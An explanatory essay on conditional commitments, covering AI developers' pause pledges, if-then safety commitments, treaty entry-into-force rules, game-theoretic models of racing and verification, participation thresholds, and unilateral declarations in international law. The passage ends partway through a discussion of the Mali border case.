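# Commitments that bind only if others join: conditional undertakings in international agreements and AI safety pledges

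## What a conditional commitment is and the problem it addresses

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that trains the Claude AI models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that might one day design their own successors. The company wrote that, given a means of checking on competitors, it expected it would "slow down or temporarily pause, if other developers at or near the frontier" did the same "in a verifiable manner". The frontier means the most capable models that anyone is training.

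A statement of this form is a conditional commitment, an undertaking whose duty begins only if specified others accept the same duty or a matching one. Anthropic's sentence is a weak example because it uses the words "we expect". States regularly make such commitments. In 2010 the European Union offered to raise its target for cutting carbon pollution from 20 percent to 30 percent if other countries also acted. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) cites this offer as an explicit example and counts more than 120 countries whose climate pledges depend on either money from abroad or stronger policy elsewhere. A pledge to cut emissions once richer countries pay for the work does not fit the definition, because the paying countries take on no duty to cut their own.

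The trigger is the event that brings a conditional duty into force. A participation threshold is a trigger that depends on how many parties have joined, which ones they are or how large they are. "If other countries also acted" is a poor trigger because it doesn't specify which countries must act or how much they must do.

### The difference from an if-then commitment

AI policy already had a device with a similar name, the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. Karnofsky's example is a model that could coach a malicious actor through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological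 one. The developer could release the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice out of it, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The duty in that example depends on what the model can do. If a competitor builds the same model without safeguards, the developer must still honour the duty and bear the commercial cost. A conditional commitment depends on what other parties do, and it can take effect whether or not a dangerous capability has appeared. If the others do not join, the duty never begins, so the commitment can fail without anyone breaking a promise.

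A single scheme can combine an if-then condition with a conditional commitment. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models. Work resumes once defined safety thresholds are met. The failed test is an if-then condition. The scheme is also a conditional commitment if each developer makes joining conditional on its rivals joining.

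### How treaties handle the condition

Conditional commitments are so common among states that treaty law has terms for them. Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

Negotiators first settle a text, and states sign it. Where the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet commit a state to the treaty's terms. It shows that the state is willing to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. It also immediately obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the later, formal act by which the state consents to the treaty. The interval gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any necessary laws. For a treaty with many members, the government then normally deposits its instrument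 of ratification with a depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's records.

Even then the state may owe nothing under the main provisions, because the treaty may not have entered into force. Entry into force is when a treaty starts to bind the states that have consented to it, and the treaty itself usually sets the conditions. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists the common ones: a fixed number of consenting states, sometimes a requirement that these include a certain category of states, and sometimes an extra waiting period after that. The Vienna Convention calls a state that has consented a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force, and a "party" once the treaty is in force for it. A contracting State that is still waiting for others to consent is in the same position as anyone who has made a conditional commitment.

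A treaty enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented, unless the treaty sets a different rule or the negotiators have agreed on one. The legal default is therefore the highest possible threshold, and a drafter who wants a lower one has to write it into the treaty.

Once a treaty enters into force, the condition for its entry into force no longer applies. Under Article 26 of the convention, "every treaty in force is binding upon the parties to it", and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept).

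None of this applies to Anthropic's sentence, because the convention covers treaties between states and a company cannot ratify one. As Scientific American pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, a slowdown would need rival companies and several governments to accept the same limits at the same time, with no treaty obliging them.

### A two-party example

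A simple game shows why a party might make its commitment conditional on others joining. Two developers, A and B, can each race or slow down. The payoffs are invented, and each includes everything a developer cares about, both profit and safety. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

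Suppose A and B each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the AI companies in July 2026. By then, more than 1,200 of their employees had signed a petition acknowledging that no single lab could slow down alone.

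Suppose A tries to break the pattern by promising to slow down whatever B does, and B believes it. B would get 3 by slowing down as well and 4 by racing, so B races and A gets 0. The more believable the promise, the safer it is for B to exploit it. A foresees this and makes no promise. Felstead's account of the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic technological risks, fits this pattern. The letter called on all labs to pause training runs for six months and drew tens of thousands of signatures. No lab paused, in Felstead's view because none could be confident that the others would follow.

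Now suppose A says, "I will slow if you bind yourself to slow." If B binds itself, both slow and B gets 3. If B refuses, A has no duty to slow and keeps racing, so the best B can do is race too, for 1. B can no longer get 4, because A will never slow while B is free to race, so B accepts the offer. The offer also improves A's position, and the worst outcome, a refusal, leaves A with the 1 it already had.

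The words "bind yourself" matter because they make A's promise depend on B's legal consent, which B can give while still racing. Both sides can then consent first and have their duties start on the same day, as happens when a treaty enters into force. Had A said "I slow once you have slowed", B would have to go first and spend some time in the cell with a payoff of 0. If B answered with the same sentence, both could wait forever in good faith. Anthropic's sentence refers to what other developers do, so it leaves open the problem of who goes first.

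### What the example takes for granted

The argument holds only if each side gets more from mutual slowing (3) than from mutual racing (1), which some people in the industry would dispute. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe developers get 2 each per round and two safe ones get 1 each, an ordering game theorists call Deadlock. A conditional offer is useless with those payoffs, since B would get 1 for accepting and 2 for refusing. But the risk of disaster accumulates in that experiment. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so safe play has the higher expected payoff once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. Two governments that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether mutual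 slowing is better for them, and the wording of a condition will not settle that.

The example also has the players choose only once, without seeing each other's choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead adjust their speed continuously, with no agreement and no government. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone). At high risk, holding back is the only equilibrium, because a firm that races endangers its own future profits and no longer has the temptation that the payoff of 4 created in the example. At intermediate risk, both patterns are possible. A conditional commitment looks most useful there, because each firm would hold back if it expected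 the other to. At high risk, the firms hardly need one. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model too, because a firm whose new capabilities stay hidden for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The biggest assumption is that a developer that binds itself to slow down actually does so. Suppose B binds itself and A slows down, but B secretly keeps racing. B again gets 4 by racing while A slows down, and A gets 0, so A is no better off than if its promise had been unconditional.

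Whether A's checking prevents this depends on q, the probability that A discovers the cheating in time to start racing again, which returns both sides to a payoff of 1. Cheating is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, to B, while honest slowing is worth 3, so B has no reason to cheat if q is at least one third. If discovery also brings a penalty that lowers B's payoff by f, the required probability falls to 1/(3 + f). With a penalty of 2, a one-in-five chance of discovery is enough. Checking and punishment can partly substitute for each other, but no penalty works without some chance of discovery.

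In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works through a fuller version for a pause between two rival countries. The payoffs have the same ordering: 3.2 for cheating successfully, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. With these payoffs, a detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to deter cheating. Gan says the payoffs are illustrative and that no evidence guides some of the values behind them, so the model's structure is more useful than the percentage, which should not be applied to any real agreement.

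An agreement can deter cheating without reliably catching it. A 32 percent chance of detection leaves a country with no reason to cheat, but one that cheated anyway would get away with it 68 percent of the time. Monitoring must also use up less than cooperation gains. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and monitoring uses up about 0.86 of that; if it used up twice as much, the agreement would not be worth joining. For the threatened response to be believable, a country that discovers cheating must prefer going back to the race over sitting still (here 1.0 against 0.6). Even when all these conditions hold, the agreement makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium in which each side expects the other to cheat and so does best by cheating.

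Checking compliance is especially hard for AI. Anthropic acknowledges that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous".

The evidence on whether people respond to conditional offers the way B does is mixed. Aklin and colleagues put hypothetical climate pledges to more than 10,000 respondents in countries with high emissions. A foreign country's conditional pledge did not raise support for cuts at home, but an unconditional pledge raised it slightly if it went beyond what the respondent already favoured. The respondents were members of the public reacting to a description, with no agreement under negotiation, so the result is more relevant to conditional pledges as publicity than to their use in a negotiation. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in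 which a leader's conditional promise could draw larger contributions from followers when it was credible, or when carrying it out made a substantial difference to them. Neither factor had a significant effect when the leader stood to take a disproportionate share of the gains. The table does not show that problem because it splits the benefit evenly, 3 and 3.

### The decisions a drafter faces

Anyone writing a conditional commitment has six things to decide, and the order matters because the early answers limit the later ones.

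1. **Whether a threshold helps at all.** With two parties the condition changes B's choice from 3 against 4 to 3 against 1. With many parties one refusal may change nothing, and some would have acted anyway.
2. **Legal form.** States can choose a treaty or a political promise that creates no legal duty, and a state can sometimes bind itself by a declaration of its own. Companies have fewer options. Felstead warns that under US antitrust law a court might treat a pause agreed between competitors as an illegal restriction of output.
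3. **The trigger.** "Other developers at or near the frontier" does not settle who counts, or who decides that they have joined.
4. **The waiting period.** Parties that commit early may wait years for the rest. The Vienna Convention forbids them to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and it lets negotiators agree to apply a treaty provisionally.
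5. **Checking.** The drafter has to settle what each side may inspect, who pays, and how quickly a finding must arrive for the other side still to be able to act on it.
6. **Exit.** The text has to state what a party may do when another cheats or leaves, and what ends the duty if everyone complies. A pause with no agreed end is a much larger thing to ask of a rival than a pause of twelve months.

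## Deciding whether a participation threshold would change anyone's choice

When two developers bargain, a refusal by either one ends the deal, so each knows that its own answer decides the outcome. In a larger group, a single party's answer often matters much less. If ninety of a hundred countries have joined a climate treaty, the next country's decision barely affects the climate, and that country can be a free rider, benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself. Some participation thresholds can make a party's answer decisive again, but only for some parties.

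### Ten parties and three thresholds

In an invented example, ten parties can each restrain themselves in some way, such as cutting pollution or slowing a research programme. A party that restrains itself gives up 10 and provides a benefit of 3 to each of the ten parties, including itself. Restraint therefore leaves it 7 worse off than it would otherwise be, whether it acts alone or joins two or eight others. Without an agreement, nobody restrains themselves and everybody gets 0, although each would get 30 − 10 = 20 if all ten did.

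Suppose the ten parties can join a treaty whose duty begins once k of them have signed, with signing counting as final consent. If exactly k sign, each signer gets 3k − 10. This is −1 with three signers and 2 with four, so four is the smallest group that gains from restraint. Outsiders each get 3k, 10 more than each signer. The total for all ten parties is 20k, because each signer's restraint produces 30 in benefits across the group and takes 10 from the signer.

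| Threshold | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 140 |
| 10 | 20 | (no outsiders) | 200 |

With the threshold at seven, suppose exactly seven parties sign. If any one of them had refused, the treaty would have failed and that party would have received 0 instead of 11. Each of the seven is therefore pivotal, meaning its choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold. The three outsiders are not pivotal, and any of them that joined would give up 10 to gain 3. No party gains by changing its choice alone, so this is an equilibrium.

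With a threshold of seven, eight signatures would not be a stable outcome, because any of the eight signatories could have stayed out, left the treaty in force and been better off by 7. The same reasoning applies to the other thresholds, so a treaty that succeeds in this example attracts exactly the number of parties it requires, even if its drafter hoped for more.

There is also a bad equilibrium in which nobody signs, because one signature does not bring the treaty into force and so no party gains by being first. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) analyses a general version of this game and excludes this outcome by counting only strict equilibria, in which anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off. The no-agreement outcome is not strict, because a party that signs a treaty that never takes effect ends up no worse off.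 This makes the outcome fragile, but real parties could still get stuck in it.

Only the threshold of ten ensures that signing is never worse than refusing. If the other nine sign, signing brings 20 and refusing brings 0. If any of them refuses, both choices bring 0. Under the threshold of seven, a party has to guess how many others will sign. If exactly six others sign, signing brings 11 more than refusing, but if seven or more do, it brings 7 less. Each party would prefer to be one of the three outsiders, and the payoffs don't determine which of the 120 possible groups of seven will sign.

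A party can claim a place outside the agreement by refusing early and in public. Once three parties have refused, each of the other seven is pivotal and has to choose between 11 and 0. McEvoy points out in *Not It* that most such coalitions don't require everyone to take part, which creates an incentive to free-ride.

### Parties that gain nothing and parties that would act anyway

Requiring everyone to join produces the largest total payoff and leaves no free riders, but it also gives each party a veto. If one of the ten gets no benefit from anyone's restraint, joining would leave it 10 worse off, so it refuses. Under a threshold of ten, the other nine then get 0 too. With a threshold of nine, they go ahead and get 27 − 10 = 17 each. Treaty law requires unanimity by default, so if the drafter doesn't write a threshold, any one party can block the agreement.

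The nine could instead pay the tenth party to join. Its restraint would be worth 3 to each of them, or 27 in all, and would cost it 10, so both sides could gain from a deal. The size of the payment depends on the threshold. If the treaty needs all ten, the nine get nothing without the last party, which could hold out for as much as 180, their entire gain. If the treaty takes effect with nine, they already gain 17 each and would pay at most the 27 that the tenth party adds.

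Another difficulty arises when some parties would restrain themselves without any treaty. Say that two of the ten have very low costs and would act regardless. The other eight then get 6 if the treaty fails, instead of 0. If the threshold is four and counts the two willing parties, the two others needed to reach it would each get only 12 − 10 = 2, so they will refuse. The threshold has to rise to six before a signer does better (18 − 10 = 8) than it would if the treaty failed. In this example, the threshold must always exceed the number of parties that would act anyway by at least four. The willing parties also have a reason to look reluctant, because the others have less to fear from the treaty failing if they know that some parties will act anyway.

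### Who chooses the number

The parties to a negotiation, including those that hope to stay outside the agreement, set the threshold themselves. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models this as a three-stage game. Countries first set the minimum number of members, then each decides whether to sign, and finally they settle policies such as how far to cut pollution. In the model, the countries adopt a threshold that constrains them, and a partial coalition forms.

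Their result explains why a country that doesn't intend to sign may still vote for a threshold. In the ten-party example, a party that is sure to stay outside gets 21 under a threshold of seven and 0 if no agreement forms. It would do best with a threshold of nine, which would give it 27, compared with 20 as one of ten signers.

A party that doesn't know whether it will end up inside the agreement reasons differently. McEvoy and colleagues assume that each player expects the same chance of being inside, which in the example is k in ten. The expected payoff is then 2k, or 8, 14 and 20 for the three thresholds in the table, so such a party votes for ten. Negotiators are therefore likely to choose a higher threshold if they set it before anyone knows who will hold out.

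Economists disagree about whether every country ends up joining. *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, a survey by Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), reports that all countries join when they are identical and fully informed. It lists the model of Carraro and colleagues under this result, although Carraro and colleagues themselves describe a coalition that only some countries join.

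Differences between countries make full participation harder to reach. In the model in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015), a rule requiring every country to join would still be efficient, but countries with enough bargaining power manage to stay out. Delegates to climate talks seem to see their interests similarly. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), which draws on a worldwide survey of these delegates, reports that small countries with little bargaining power tend to prefer high thresholds.

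A majority vote on the participation threshold may also fail to settle on one, because every proposed threshold can lose to some other. Wangler and colleagues describe this result in a model by Harstad, where countries differ and are unsure of the costs and benefits. Harstad nevertheless argues in *Flexible Integration* that minimum participation rules, together with rules that make some participation mandatory, generally work better than forcing all members to move together.

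Doubt about who will be able to sign is a reason to set a lower threshold. *Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993) models identical countries that cannot be sure a coalition will form. Wangler and colleagues infer from this model that requiring every country to join may be a mistake.

The ten-party example shows how large the effect can be. If each party has an independent one-in-ten chance of being unable to sign, perhaps because its legislature votes the treaty down, all ten can sign only 35 percent of the time. Assuming that exactly the required number sign whenever enough parties can, a threshold of ten gives an expected total of about 70, less than the 80 from a threshold of four. A threshold of nine gives about 133, eight about 149 and seven about 138. Requiring everyone to sign is the best choice only if each party has at least about a 99 percent chance of being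 able to.

Setting the threshold one too high or too low reduces the expected total by 7 to 11 percent, so a drafter with rough estimates can still come close to the best result. Black and colleagues similarly find that the best threshold in their model stays fairly stable as circumstances vary. They also find that a large number of countries may improve the prospects for a treaty.

### What people do in the laboratory

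McEvoy and colleagues tested the game with 72 people, who played in fixed groups of six for 20 rounds. Each round began with a one-minute vote on the threshold, from one to six, and the players could see one another's current choices as they voted. The number with the most votes became the threshold. The players then had another minute to join or refuse. Decisions were final and everyone could follow the count, so the last players to decide knew whether the group needed them to reach the threshold. Joining cost a player 10 and, in the simplest version, gave each of the six players 4.5, so those who joined came out ahead only if at least three did.

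In half of the groups every contribution was useful, so the best outcome was for all six players to join. These groups chose a threshold of six in 72 percent of rounds and met it in 95 percent of those rounds. Across all the thresholds they chose, a coalition formed in 85 percent of rounds, an average of 4.8 players contributed, and the groups earned 87.5 percent of the maximum possible. In three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum, groups earned 60.5, 22 and 57.9 percent of the maximum. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

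In the other groups, contributions after the third added nothing. The best outcome was for three players to contribute and three to contribute nothing, and the groups did much worse at reaching it. Coalitions formed in 47.5 percent of rounds, and only about half of those used the efficient threshold of three. The groups earned 68.7 percent of the maximum. In about a quarter of rounds they chose a threshold of six, although half of the contributions it required would be wasted. When they chose three, they failed to reach it in 31 of 59 rounds.

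Most of those failures were deliberate. In 29 of the 31, the player who blocked the coalition had voted for a threshold of three or more, and 18 of these players had voted for exactly three. In the version with equal payoffs, a successful coalition of three would have left the blocker 3.5 better off than failure did, but each outsider 13.5 better off. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the refusals to inequality aversion, a willingness to give up money to avoid ending up behind others.

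They model this aversion as a loss proportional to the average distance by which the other players are ahead. In the ten-party example, a signer under the threshold of four is 6.7 behind on average and gains only 2, so it refuses if it counts more than 30 percent of the gap as a loss. Under the threshold of seven, the average gap is 3.3 and the gain is 11, so a party would have to count the gap more than three times over to refuse. A low threshold may therefore be harder to reach than it looks, because a few parties must accept a small gain while many others take a large one. Governments may care less about being behind than laboratory experiments would suggest, or more if voters object to paying for other countries.

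*Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) reports a far less encouraging result. Participants played only once. Coordination often failed, and thresholds imposed by the experimenters were ineffective at best and often made matters worse. McEvoy's groups had 20 rounds, chose their own threshold and could watch one another decide, and any of these differences might explain their better results. Treaty negotiators also choose their own threshold and can see who has joined, but they do not get 20 attempts at the same treaty.

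A threshold also depends on what joining requires of each party. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared three things a group might negotiate about. According to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, which describes the design, four players with unequal positions bargained over a computer network for real money and signed a binding contract. A single minimum contribution for everyone worked significantly and substantially better than individual commitments like those in the Paris Agreement on climate change, and it also worked better than a more complicated common commitment. Because the contract was binding, the experiment did not test whether parties would keep an agreement after reaching it.

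Alternatively, each party could name its own threshold. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism in which each participant picks a number k and sends a message that it will contribute if at least k participants contribute in total. In the ten-party example, a party that names four or more cannot lose, whatever the others say. Reischmann and Oechssler call such messages unexploitable. They prove that if participants stick to unexploitable messages and keep switching to messages that serve them better, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would help one participant without hurting another. A Pareto-efficient outcome can still include free riders. If nine parties restrained themselves and the tenth stayed out, the outcome would be Pareto efficient, since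 joining would leave the tenth 7 worse off.

### Whether the others would really walk away

The main objection to the theory is that it assumes the parties do nothing if they miss the threshold. Suppose the treaty requires ten parties and one refuses. The other nine now get 0 each, but they could drop the clause, make a new treaty among themselves and get 17 each. If the tenth party expects this, it refuses, because it gets 27 by free riding on the other nine and only 20 by joining. The next party can reason the same way about the remaining eight, and so on until four are left. Participation stops falling at four because three parties would lose by restraining themselves, so they would not continue without a fourth. By then the total gain has fallen from 200 to 80.

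The objection matters because theorists rely heavily on the minimum participation clause to explain why large treaties form. Finus (2004) notes in *Modesty pays* that the standard economic model of environmental treaties predicts small coalitions and cannot account for one as large as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Finus lists the clause among six changes that theorists have made to the model. The clause can explain high participation only if the parties would stand by it.

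One reply is that the threat to walk away can deter a refusal even if the others might not carry it out. Under a threshold of ten, a party that refuses gets 27 if the rest go ahead and 0 if they give up, while joining gives it 20. Refusing is better only if the party is more than 74 percent sure that the rest will go ahead, so a 26 percent chance of collapse is enough to keep it in. For a threshold of k, the chance needed is 7/(3(k − 1)), which is 39 percent for seven and 58 percent for five. The threat can be less credible under a high threshold because each signer has more to lose. But after one party refuses, nine parties that could still get 17 each will be more tempted to go ahead than four that could get 2 each.

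Renegotiation also takes time. If the benefits arrive evenly and the agreement ends on a fixed date, a refusing party gets nothing until the others have written a replacement, then 27 per period. A party no longer gains by refusing once the delay takes up 26 percent of the agreement's life, which is about three months of a twelve-month pause but more than five years of a 20-year treaty. So this reply is convincing for short agreements but weak for long ones, unless a replacement needs new approval in every country.

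Governments that meet again in other negotiations may have another reason to stand firm, because giving way once invites refusals the next time. Reputation is another of the six changes on Finus's list. The blockers in the experiment by McEvoy and colleagues also show that people sometimes refuse to contribute while others free ride, even when contributing would leave them better off. But the experiment ended the round whenever a group missed its threshold, so players could not renegotiate, and the high success rates are not evidence against the objection.

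The most reliable protection is a threshold that the parties would have no reason to abandon. In the two-developer game, A had no reason to slow alone, so B's refusal ended the deal. A larger group can also have a member whose refusal would end the deal. In a modified version of the example, one large party gives up 25 to provide everyone with 20, while each of nine small parties gives up 10 to provide everyone with 1. If the large party refuses, the other nine would each take a net loss of 1 by continuing, so it cannot expect a free ride. If a small party refuses, all the others still gain by going ahead. A requirement that the large party join is therefore believable, but a requirement that every small party join is not.

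### Questions for the drafter

- **What would each party do if there were no agreement?** A threshold should count on changing the choices of the others. If nearly everyone would act anyway, it may only give them a reason to wait.
- **How many more parties must join before a signer gains?** The threshold has to be at least this high. If the number exceeds the parties that could plausibly join, the drafter needs to lower the cost of the duty or look for another device.
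- **Does each party whose consent the text requires come out ahead?** A party that does not will block the agreement unless the others pay it or leave it out.
- **How likely is each government or company to obtain approval at home?** Even a modest chance of failure, repeated across many parties, can make a requirement of full participation worse than a much lower threshold.
- **Would the signers tolerate the outsiders' gains?** If they would resent them enough to refuse, a threshold that looks efficient on paper may fail in the vote to join.
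- **If one required party refused, would the rest stop, and how long would a replacement deal take?** If they would go ahead within weeks, the condition gives that party little reason to join.

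## Choosing the legal form: treaty, unilateral declaration or political pledge

In the two-developer game, A's offer worked because B could bind itself first and slow down later, on the same day as A. Governments that want to copy this can conclude a treaty, make a unilateral declaration or exchange political commitments. A unilateral declaration is a statement by a single state that legally binds that state if it shows an intention to be bound. Political commitments are promises that states intend to keep but that create no legal duty. The choice of form affects whether a state can consent before it has to perform, who can hold it to its commitment and how it can withdraw.

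### Treaties: consent now, duty later

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can consent to a treaty in several ways. A signature is enough if the treaty gives it that effect. Otherwise a state usually ratifies after signing, exchanges documents with the other side, or accedes, which means joining a treaty it did not sign. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, consent by ratification or accession counts from when the states exchange their instruments, deposit them with the depositary or, if they have agreed to this, send a notification. Until the treaty enters into force, a state that has consented is in B's position, committed but still free to race.

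Two states can become bound at the same time. In February 2011 the American and Russian foreign ministers exchanged instruments of ratification for New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and it entered into force that day. With more parties, drafters normally use a participation threshold. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters, reproduces the clause for an international study group on copper, which was to take effect definitively once states with at least 80 percent of the copper trade had notified their acceptance.

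A treaty's clause on entry into force has to apply before the treaty itself is in force. The Vienna Convention therefore provides that clauses on consent, entry into force, reservations and the depositary's work apply as soon as the negotiators adopt the text. The method for counting ratifications is binding from that point, but the main duty binds only once the treaty enters into force. A state that consents after that normally takes on the duty immediately.

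A government sometimes wants a condition that the other states refuse to put in the treaty, such as joining only if a particular rival does. It can delay its own ratification until the rival has ratified, but if the rival does the same, neither may ever join. Writing the condition into its instrument of ratification is also risky, because the other states may dispute whether it has consented to the treaty. A condition about a named party therefore belongs in the treaty itself, where all the parties have agreed to it.

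Treaty law also provides for reciprocity after a treaty enters into force. A state may join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for that state. The reservation then changes the provision to the same extent for the other parties in their dealings with that state. This works well for duties that states owe each other in pairs, such as how they treat each other's diplomats, but badly for a slowdown in AI research. A country can't slow its research towards one treaty partner while racing against another, so a single reservation could undo the bargain for everybody.

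Under the Vienna Convention, a reservation to a treaty needs every party's acceptance if only a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on the condition that the whole text applies to all. Expressly forbidding reservations is safer than relying on this rule because it avoids arguments about what each state considered essential.

The parties to a treaty can hold each other to it. A state outside the treaty takes on a duty under it only if the parties intended this and the state accepts the duty expressly in writing. Such a state can gain a right if the parties intended to give it one, and its assent is presumed unless it indicates otherwise. A party can't excuse a breach by citing its domestic law, and it can leave only as the treaty or the Vienna Convention allows. The treaty's terms can still make leaving easy. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty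 in 2002 after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required.

Drafters can't rely on the general law of treaties to fill every gap. Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, argues that the lawyers who prepared the Vienna Convention knew private law better than public law and so treated a treaty as a contract between states. In Klabbers's view, the convention works well for simple bargains but poorly for more complicated undertakings. "We stop when you stop" between two countries is close to a simple bargain, but an agreement with inspectors, changing technical limits and a growing membership is more complicated and needs its own rules to fill most of these gaps.

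### Declarations by one state

The law on unilateral declarations comes largely from a dispute over French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Australia and New Zealand sued France in May 1973. Australia had already asked for an assurance that the tests would stop, and France had not given one. France maintained that its tests broke no rule of international law and did not appear in court.

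In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. In a diplomatic note, France told New Zealand that these would be the last atmospheric tests "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had left out the note's qualification, he agreed that he had.

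The International Court of Justice (1974) held that France's statements, taken as a whole, legally obliged it to hold no more atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. A state binds itself this way if it makes an undertaking publicly and intends to be bound. Other states don't have to give anything in return, accept the undertaking or reply to it. The court also held that France had not kept an "arbitrary power of reconsideration".

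Australia had read the statements differently. Its attorney-general told the Senate in September 1974 that the country had no legal protection against further atmospheric tests. The court held that it did, and ended the case on the ground that nothing was left to decide. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the decision, points out that the court thereby chose not to address whether the tests were illegal. Finding a binding promise let the judges avoid that difficult question, which is one reason to be careful about predicting the same result elsewhere.

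The obligation was also narrow. In 1995, after France announced a new series of underground tests, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The court refused because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body that works to codify international law, drew on this judgment and later ones for its ten Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries by virtue of their office, and other officials can do so within their own fields if they have authority. A declaration can be oral or written and can address one state or the whole world. It creates a duty only if it is clear and specific. The states concerned may rely on it and demand that the declaring state respect it. Companies can't use this form because the principles cover only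 states.

Other governments' reactions count as evidence of what a declaration means. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council made statements about their nuclear weapons to the Conference on Disarmament, and states without such weapons questioned whether the statements were binding. The International Law Commission remarks that the statements' content supported these doubts. A drafter who wants a binding promise should therefore be concerned if those it is meant to reassure don't believe it is binding.

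A state can't withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily. The principles list three considerations: any terms in the declaration about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. The list is open-ended, so a government can't be sure in advance that its reasons for withdrawing will be good enough.

None of the ten principles deals with a promise that takes effect only if another state does something, and France's promise had no such condition. But both the court and the commission make the duty depend on the terms of the declaration, so a condition in those terms should be part of what the state has promised. Suppose a government declares, in language that clearly creates a legal obligation, that it will stop an activity for a year if a named neighbour stops by 1 March. If the neighbour stops in February, it has a good argument that the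 government's duty has begun.

The neighbour's position is weaker than it would be under a treaty, though. When the scope of a unilateral obligation is in doubt, the International Law Commission requires a restrictive interpretation, which favours the state that made the promise. If the condition had been "comparable steps" by the neighbour, the declaring government could say that the steps were not comparable, and the presumption would support that reading. By then the neighbour would have stopped. A unilateral declaration also does not bind the neighbour unless the neighbour clearly accepts an obligation, so the neighbour could start again in April without breaking any promise of its own.

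The rules on withdrawal also leave unclear whether a government can take back its offer before the neighbour acts on it. Once the neighbour has stopped in reliance on the declaration, withdrawing it would look arbitrary. Before then, there may be little reliance to protect, so the government would probably have more freedom to withdraw. It could avoid a dispute by stating in the declaration how long the offer remains open.

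### What the Mali case means for "we will if you will"

In December 1974 fighting broke out between Mali and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) over part of their border, and a commission of the Organization of African Unity mediated. In an interview the following April, Mali's president said his government would comply even if the commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. The commission never finished its work, but one of its subcommissions proposed a frontier line. Burkina Faso argued in court that the president's statement had made this proposal binding on Mali. Mali's lawyers called the remark "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

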